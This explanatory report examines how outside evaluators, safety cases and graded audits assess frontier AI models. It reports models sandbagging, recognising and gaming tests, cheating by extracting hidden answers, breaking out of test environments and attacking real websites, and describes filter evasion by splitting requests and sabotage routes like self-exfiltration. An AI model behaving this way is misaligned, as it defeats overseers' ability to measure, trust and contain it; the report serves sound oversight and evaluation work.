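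A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to believe that its developers might block its release or make it unlearn the skill if it scored highly. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested, compared with 0% of runs without the threat. The newer Astra can underperform without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging, although OpenAI has shown this mainly by telling it to underperform.

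Models often notice that someone is testing them. OpenAI's system card gives these figures for how often they mentioned it in their reasoning:

| Test | Model | Runs showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests and effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| The same tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
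| The same simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and the model often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness in its coding simulation by excluding cases where either model mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The correction helps, but it misses cases where a model recognized the test without saying so. Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence of what a model is aware of. When OpenAI asked models to control the style or content of their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

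Researchers disagree about how bad this is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. The same report quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. Both may be right, since Mallen was describing current models and Selsam was describing a trend.

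Good test results could become harder to interpret. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found the model's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. METR argued that no traditional pre-release test could determine whether this had happened, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

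Test results that suggest danger need checking too. AISI's supply-chain finding would mean less if Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake. A model can also appear to have a dangerous ability when it has cheated, for example by finding the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove. AISI says that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. A dangerous result is stronger evidence than a clean one only after someone has read the record of the run and ruled out such explanations.

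### One model, several scores

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. The 50% version estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

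| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not regard any of the three resulting figures as robust, but it still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals on software and research tasks. It based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI, the model's developer,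 had shared.

The software around a model, which testers call the harness, can matter just as much. It supplies the model's tools, manages its memory and lets it retry after a mistake. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99%.

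The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same harness. The higher score shows what Astra can do with a better harness. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, a regulator should care more about this second kind of score, since a serious attacker would build or copy the better harness. A bank should ask which harness its own product will use.

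### When the tests reached real systems

Some outside tests in 2026 caused the kind of harm they were meant to prevent. In July, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. In a separate case that OpenAI (2026) described, a misconfigured test by the security firm Irregular gave a model internet access. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into that site.

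AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not told them exactly how they could use that access. It has since tightened how it grants access and added real-time monitoring to flag or stop actions outside the exercise. According to IT Brief UK, it is also reviewing its designs so that containment doesn't depend on how a model behaves. The later Astra result supports that caution, since two runs in 500 went out of bounds despite more explicit instructions. OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers agree on scope, isolation, password handling, and when to stop a test.

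Safer tests may be less realistic. Cutting off the internet protects bystanders but removes tools that a real attacker would have, so testers may underestimate a model's abilities. Simulating the internet, as AISI did for Astra, introduces mistakes that the model could notice.

### Common rules, and who writes them

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the kinds of outside assessment its members use or have considered. An outsider may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. An outsider may instead use different methods to see whether they lead to the same conclusion, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. A relying party gains least from added expertise and staff, because the developer may still decide what to test and how to read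 the results. The Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for these tests yet, which makes results hard to compare.

OpenAI's playbook says testers should state what claim a test supports, which model, harness and safeguards they tested, and how much money, time and computing they used. They should also explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, sandbagging and test questions the model had already seen. With that information, a reader of METR's report can see why the same runs produced figures of both 11.3 hours and 270 hours.

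STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, covers a narrower area. It sets out what developers should disclose in their reports about tests for chemical and biological dangers, and includes a three-page template. The group consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Outsiders can use such a standard to check whether a system card contains enough detail to judge a test, but a fully reported test can still be weak.

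The companies under test wrote both the Forum's report and OpenAI's playbook, so the advice may be self-serving. That concern is weaker for OpenAI's call for bigger budgets and better harnesses, which make its models look more capable and therefore more dangerous. It applies more to what the documents leave to the developer. The Forum describes developers bringing in assessors at "the times and depths" most likely to give useful results, which in practice lets the developer decide. OpenAI's playbook sets no minimum length for a test, gives testers no right to publish, and leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, the area where a model's awareness of being tested does the most damage.

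The most common complaint is too little time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, said in its disclosure that OpenAI had agreed to give it five for Astra but gave it four. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements for outside testing would change this. The case for letting developers set the deadline is weak. They can argue that nobody knows their systems better and that fixed rules would soon be out of date, but these are mainly good reasons to consult them about methods.

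Control over publication raises a similar problem. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post. The two had an informal understanding that the review was only to protect confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

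## What does a written safety case add to test results?

Test results show a bank what a model did in the tests, but the bank has to work out for itself what that means for the product it is buying. A safety case puts that reasoning in writing so that others can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

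Britain adopted the method one hazardous industry at a time. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament required commercial nuclear sites to hold licences, and licence conditions now oblige operators to write safety cases. Explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations. Railway companies had to produce them from 1994, and the Ministry of Defence requires them for military aircraft. In all these industries, the operator has to show why its system is safe instead of just following a regulator's list of precautions. This approach suits technology that the operator understands much better than any inspector.

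*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers. It says they should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

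### Building one for the bank

Several recent AI safety cases follow a scheme called Claims–Arguments–Evidence. The author divides a top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a log. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects the evidence and sub-claims to the claim above them. The author also lists the assumptions and what safety engineers call defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate the argument if they proved right.

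The developer told the bank that its model, with safeguards on, gives no substantial help with a serious cyberattack. To turn this into a top claim, the developer has to replace the vague words with specific ones. It might write, "During the one-year contract, this model will not enable anyone to take over a defended company network if they could not have done so with public tools." If tests have already shown that the model is good at hacking, the developer can't argue that the model lacks the ability, so the case has to rest on the developer's precautions.

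| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards hold against a specialist team working for six weeks | Outside experts attack them with that budget and fail | Real attackers have no more skill or time | A universal jailbreak is already circulating |
| The bank's version keeps the safeguards that the experts attacked | Configuration records, and some of the attacks repeated on the bank's version | Nobody changes a filter or adds a tool without a new test | An engineer turns off a filter to fix a fault |
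| Thieves can't copy the model's weights | Hired intruders try to steal them and fail | Staff with access are honest | An employee sells a copy |

The argument joining these to the top claim is that an attacker must get help either through the bank's product or from a stolen copy. But an attacker could also be someone to whom the developer gives access in another way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in one of its own risk reports. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. The company searched the affected conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the model. Staff read those 62, plus a random sample of 30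 from the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The filters' test scores alone would have given a reader no reason to ask about contractors. With the written argument, the reader can dispute a specific statement, "either through the bank's product or from a stolen copy", and the developer can then add a fourth sub-claim.

### Other ways to argue

AISI has worked with other groups on outlines for several kinds of argument. With GovAI, it produced a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with hacking. The developer maps out how an attack would cause harm, chooses tasks that stand in for the hard steps, and then tests the model on them. This argument gets harder to make as models improve. A developer will struggle to make it for a model that can finish AISI's 32-step simulated break-in, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

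AISI and Redwood Research sketched a control argument, which allows that the model itself may be hostile. In their example, a model used inside a company tries to leak sensitive data. One team makes the model attack, another runs the company's defences, and the results are evidence of whether the defences would hold. AISI has also sketched an argument that a model is honest because its training used debate, in which AI systems challenge each other's answers. This argument depends more on theory, so a relying party should expect weaker evidence for it than for the other two.

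A developer can combine these arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp, adapted from an earlier Google DeepMind case that relied on inability. Many of the doubts it lists would defeat an inability argument alone, but they weaken this case less because RobotCorp also relies heavily on control. One step, which had treated two kinds of oversight as equivalent, was withdrawn because the evidence for substituting one for the other was missing. Other doubts remain open and show where the case needs more evidence.

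### Three sub-claims at 90%

Suppose each of the three sub-claims in the bank's case is 90% likely to be true, and that the top claim needs all of them. If they are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all three are true is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If the three sub-claims are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. Each sub-claim looked fairly secure, yet there is more than a one-in-four chance that at least one is false. With ten sub-claims at 90%, the figure would be 35%. To be 95% confident in a case with three, the developer would need more than 98% confidence in each. The 73% measures confidence in the argument, so the bank shouldn't read it as a 27% chance of an attack. Weights can be poorly protected for years without anyone stealing them.

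Sub-claims are often not independent. In the RobotCorp case, two claims rest on the same method of testing with proxy tasks, so both lose their support if the method is wrong. The paper lists this shared dependence as a defeater.

A shared cause of error can raise the 73% figure. If the three sub-claims are always either all true or all false, all three are true 90% of the time. If no two are ever false together, all three are true 70% of the time. Every other pattern falls between those two figures. But a shared cause also makes the figure depend heavily on whether that cause is present. Suppose one team used one method to check all three sub-claims, and there is a 20% chance the method is unsound. If it is sound, each sub-claim is 97.5% likely to be true, and if it is unsound, 60%. Overall, each sub-claim is still 90% likely to be true.

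| | One shared method | Three separate methods |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the whole case | 78% | 73% |
| After a reviewer finds one method unsound | 22% | 49% |

Shared errors do more direct harm when safeguards are meant to back each other up. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the developer trained both filters on the same examples, they may miss the same requests, and up to 10% get through. A developer who multiplied the two rates would then underestimate the share getting through by up to a factor of ten. So a reader should check what the pieces of evidence have in common before relying on how many there are.

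None of these percentages comes from a real case. Safety cases for AI mostly express confidence in words rather than numbers. Someone who writes "very unlikely" four times has still made a calculation of this kind without showing it.

### METR and the gpt-oss experiments

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, METR reviewed one step in the company's reasoning about the model, and published its account of the review that October. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain it, and an attacker can strip its safeguards. Before release, OpenAI therefore retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and checked whether it reached the "High" level in the company's safety framework.

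OpenAI kept METR's review narrow, considering only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved or added to the tests, and could be carried out in 14 business days with obtainable data. METR saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and records from a trial on an older model. It also met the researchers. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise, or what an attacker could do with more money than OpenAI had assumed. METR made 17 recommendations.

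| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bring out more of the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Run further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Add a safeguard | 1 | 0 |
| Supply other information | 3 | 1 |

That makes eight, although OpenAI counted nine. METR rated six of the recommendations as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them. One was to check ProtocolQA, a test that involves finding errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so the result on this one mattered a lot. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also included biology examples closer to the test in its retraining data, explained its assumptions about the attacker, and gave figures for refusals.

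The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it decides whether a model is "High" through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. This is a serious gap because METR could judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not how dangerous the model would have had to be for OpenAI to call it "High".

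OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. It asked METR to remove one passage, a comparison with the confidential draft about these same thresholds. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to full safety cases. The company wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 as practice for duties that its own policy might later impose. The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. METR reviewed that report and its successor, on Claude Opus 4.6.

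The second report considers eight routes to disaster, such as the model hiding weaknesses in code to help later models, poisoning their training data or copying itself out of the company's control. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the whole argument. METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and agreed or mostly agreed with Anthropic about each of the eight routes. Its verdicts were more mixed on the four general claims underlying the conclusion about risk.

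| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning, according to METR | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals that it pursues consistently | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| Anthropic's tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those checks | Significant issues | Uncertain |
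| Limits on its hidden reasoning and planning, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agrees |

A written safety case shows where one claim depends on another. METR accepted that Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, but that is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them, and METR was uncertain about that. Its main worry was that the model might recognise tests, which would weaken every test result at once. METR also objected to the evidence about what the model could do by itself, because Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees.

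METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it only became available after the release.

Access to private information made some of METR's judgements more favourable and others less so. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. METR reduced the severity of one objection after Anthropic shared more results, although it also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises. Anthropic also told METR that a flawed experiment had probably overstated the model's skill at carrying out hidden tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught. But the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version had little influence on METR's conclusions.

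Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected the public version to follow its content. METR's recommendations included deeper study of whether the model recognises tests and disguises its reasoning. That study would require new experiments, so redrafting the report can't satisfy the recommendation.

Reviewers don't always agree with the developer. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was judging the argument, which can be poor even if the model is harmless. The distinction may not matter much to an insurer, which lacks grounds to rely on the claim whether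 or not the model is harmless.

SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report as a pilot. SecureBio said an outsider would need all the non-public data behind the developer's judgement, and answers to follow-up questions, to draw public conclusions about that risk. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its non-public evidence on these risks.

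### Safety cases before training continues

Most of the arguments described so far concern finished models. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of training and testing environments, so a case written just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the results. OpenAI said the documents would ideally amount to safety cases, but it called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

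The guidelines cover training, containment of the model and live monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of test recognition that would block progress. They should also keep records of agents' activity in a form nobody can alter. The guidelines don't apply to deploying a model, inside or outside the company.

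The approval process matters most for assurance. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for a Chinese financial news site, reports that someone from another team must write a dissent setting out any flaws in the case and a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the case's contents. If a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case, a plan to pause all affected runs must take effect immediately.

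By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also described a failed assumption, saying the Hugging Face break-in had shown why OpenAI shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment). Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that OpenAI's software requires every research job in which an agent generates output to be linked to an approved safety case, and that a system called Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

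This is a much stronger internal discipline than a system card, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. Outsiders got a first look in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine several claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. These would be natural sub-claims in a safety case.

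### Objections

People asked to write a case for safety tend to look for reasons why the system is safe, especially if they want to start training it. OpenAI's written dissents and the practice of listing defeaters both directly address this bias. Outside review probably helps more. Anthropic's report had already been through internal review when METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of its four general claims. Reviewers can also fall into the author's way of thinking, because they start from the author's list of dangers, though METR did notice something missing from Anthropic's report. The risk would rise if another large AI developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. But thezvi worries about relying on lists at all, and doubts that everything in OpenAI's guidelines together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This worry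 can't be fully answered, because a clever enough model might find a route to harm that neither the author nor the reviewer had thought of.

People can also write a safety case as a formality rather than to find out whether a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. METR's reasoning was slightly similar when it cited Opus 4.6's uneventful weeks in public use as evidence of safety, though METR stated this openly and gave it limited weight.

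OpenAI's Control Room could fail in the same way, because it can confirm that a job has an approved safety case but not that the case is any good. The best protection is to connect the case's assumptions to live operations, so that if somebody switches off a filter, the approval lapses and the job stops. OpenAI's plan to pause runs when a case fails is a step towards this, but it still depends on somebody noticing the failure.

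The hardest objection is that frontier AI has no agreed threshold for "safe enough", so a developer can describe almost any result as acceptable. For industrial hazards, by contrast, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that a member of the public should bear, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals, and OpenAI did not publish its thresholds for gpt-oss.

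Defenders of the method can reply that it exposes the missing threshold, whereas readers of a table of test scores may assume that somebody has one. A regulator or customer can also set its own limit and ask the developer to argue that it has been met. Developers have started to discuss common limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold should concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also suggested setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, which would help outsiders compare the capabilities of different developers' models. Someone must still decide how much risk of a cyberattack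 the bank's customers should have to accept, and a developer has no special authority to make that decision for them.

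## How is an audit graded, and how much must the auditor see?

In its reviews, METR explains which of a developer's arguments it accepted and why. But most people who rely on an audit will see only its conclusion, and an auditor who spent three weeks with a chatbot could word that conclusion much as an auditor who spent a year inside the company would. Under Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs), auditors would always state how much confidence their conclusion deserves. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

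| Level | Assurance | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

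The authors acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose guesses. Their dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon, and at the time they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated that AAL-2 audits would be possible by now if trade secrets were better protected and methods were more standardised.

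### From three weeks of tests to permanent inspection

At AAL-1, one organisation or a small team examines one system. The auditor sends requests to several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off, and can read the model's written reasoning. It also receives an organisation chart and signed statements from managers about matters such as training, and interviews a few key staff. It runs its own private tests for dangerous abilities and makes limited attempts to break the safeguards. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

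Such an audit can find dangers that standard tests reveal, safeguards that fail under simple attacks, and glaring contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take more skill to elicit, as well as any model the company hasn't mentioned. It also can't establish whether staff do what the documents say, because the auditor largely accepts managers' statements without checking them. The paper acknowledges that some professions wouldn't count this as an audit.

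An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It sees unredacted safety cases, samples of training and testing logs, and records of past incidents and computing use. It interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. It repeats some of the company's tests to check that the company ran them as described, and follows a release through the checklists and approvals to see whether anyone skipped a step. It also compares statistical patterns in model answers to confirm that the model on sale is the one it examined. It could then conclude that it had reproduced the company's test results and that this release had followed the approval procedure.

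An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and basic security failures. But the auditor assumes that the developer isn't actively deceiving it and that the areas it samples are typical of the rest. The second assumption matters even when everyone is honest. Suppose a developer made 200 decisions to change or release a system, and broke its own rules in six of them. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 53% chance of seeing none of the six. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to check 78. If the developer chooses the sample, the auditor may not see any of the six.

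At AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for years and can examine everything the company does. The auditor has full access to all the models, reads internal communications about safety, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also compares the company's declared training runs with its chip use, which could reveal a large undisclosed run. The auditor might conclude that it can see every major training run and that no hidden run exceeded an agreed size. An audit at this level would catch most concealment, but could still miss tampered chips, collusion between several parties, or a deception that corrupted the monitoring itself. Its conclusions depend on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

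AAL-4 is for a relying party that expects the company to take every opportunity to cheat. Several teams work independently, make unannounced inspections and offer rewards to whistleblowers, supported by cryptographic records and hardware checks. They might conclude that the company has kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous purposes, even if it tried to evade the checks. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" assurance and have in mind agreements between the United States and China. The relying party must still trust that nobody has invented an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography.

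The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because at AAL-3 the auditor starts looking for lies as well as mistakes. The paper acknowledges that even financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. A bank making an ordinary purchase can probably accept the remaining risk at AAL-2, but a government that suspects a developer of hiding a dangerous model can't.

### Right about the product, wrong about the company

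Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit can make an "abstraction error", where its findings are correct for one part of a company but wrong for the company as a whole.

An auditor may examine the company's safest system and miss a less safe one. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was one of OpenAI's internal systems, so a favourable audit of ChatGPT that month could have been accurate and still given the Australian government no information about that agent.

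A company may also change the configuration after the audit. In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, more explicit instructions cut the share of out-of-bounds runs from 12% to 0.4%. An auditor who tested only with those instructions would report 0.4%, but the rate could rise thirtyfold if an engineer later shortened them, even with the same model.

An attacker can divide a harmful job into requests that look innocent separately and send them from several accounts. Academic researchers demonstrated this technique before investigators found criminals using it. An auditor who tested the filter on each conversation separately would find it working properly and miss the weakness, which is that nothing compares one account with another.

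Finally, a company with a well-protected product may still protect its secrets badly. The bank's developer could have strong passwords, usage limits and monitoring on its public service but keep model weights or research records on poorly guarded servers. Testing the service would not reveal that weakness.

To avoid these errors, the authors want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. But widening an audit makes its measurements less exact. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from evaluating a model to evaluating a system and then several interacting agents adds sources of variation, and called the result "a mess". A wider audit is still worthwhile because an auditor must know that an internal agent exists before anyone can measure its behavior.

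### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a system and study its responses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and is easy to repeat. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is harder to defend now that models such as Astra often recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

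Gray-box access also lets auditors see part of how the model reached its response, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to different words. White-box access lets them see everything inside the model, including its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that this lets auditors mount stronger attacks, retrain the model and study its internal workings. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to code, training methods, documents and the developer's own test results.

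AISI's supply-chain test of Astra shows what each kind of access adds. Counting the model's actions showed how often it went out of bounds, and its written reasoning showed that it often suspected a simulation. Neither established whether Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake. With white-box access, researchers could look inside the model for signs that it believed a target was fake, even in runs where its written reasoning doesn't mention this. But methods for interpreting a model's internals are still immature, so they might not find a clear answer.

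Retraining is a more established use of white-box access. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, which an outsider who could only send requests to the model couldn't have done. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders had very little white-box access to closed models in the period they surveyed, which ended in December 2025.

An auditor can't find some problems by examining only the model. METR could have questioned Claude for months without discovering that Anthropic's scan of its training exercises had partly failed.

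The labels for access can mislead. Brundage and colleagues give written reasoning as an example of gray-box access, yet include it in the "black-box" access that an auditor gets at AAL-1. Access can also be worse in practice than on paper. Evaluators have faced very low request limits and faults that appeared only after hours of testing. Some developers have updated a model halfway through a test or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy. A relying party should look for a list of what the auditor saw and how long the auditor had access to it.

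The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor checking whether the bank's filters stop cyberattacks can learn a lot by attacking the product with the filters on and off and inspecting the configuration records. Checking whether a model has hidden goals requires much more than the model's answers, because a model with such goals could give the same answers as one without them.

### How to show secrets to an auditor

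Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An auditor who has seen a developer's defences knows where they are weak, and a thief could learn this by breaking into the auditor's computers.

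Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, because they need to inspect each other's confidential information before they know whether the deal will go ahead. They study sensitive material in clean rooms, which are isolated physical or digital spaces. They also appoint clean teams, whose members may see the material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest.

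An AI developer could put a filter's rules and logs on a computer with no outside connection. The auditor would read the files and run tests on that computer at the developer's building, then leave with its findings but no copies. For less sensitive work, the developer could give the auditor a monitored laptop. It could also record every file the auditor opens, and divide the most sensitive material among several people so that nobody outside the company sees all of it. Contracts would make the auditor liable for leaks.

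The room must also protect the auditor's secrets. If the developer can watch the tests, it can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also hide distinctive "canary" text among the questions. If a later model can reproduce that text, the developer has probably trained it on the test.

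Clean rooms can stop auditors from taking files but not from remembering what they read. An auditor who learns how one developer trains its models will still know it when working for a competitor, so developers also need to vet auditors and restrict whom they work for next. A developer that checks for trade secrets in whatever leaves the room could also use that check to hold back criticism. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending disputes over redactions to arbitration, which seems essential if outsiders are to rely on the findings. Cryptography may eventually let auditors check some claims without seeing the secrets.

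### Why conclusions expire

An audit describes a company as it was on the dates the auditor examined it. Brundage and colleagues propose checking the parts of a company that change faster more often.

| What the auditor checks | When | Question about the bank's product |
|---|---|---|
| Management, security and safety culture | Once or twice a year | Who is allowed to switch off a filter? |
| Training runs, releases and incidents | Whenever one happens | Is the new version better at hacking than the one we tested? |
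| Filters, tools, settings and patterns of use | Continuously, by automated monitoring | Is the filter we tested still on? |

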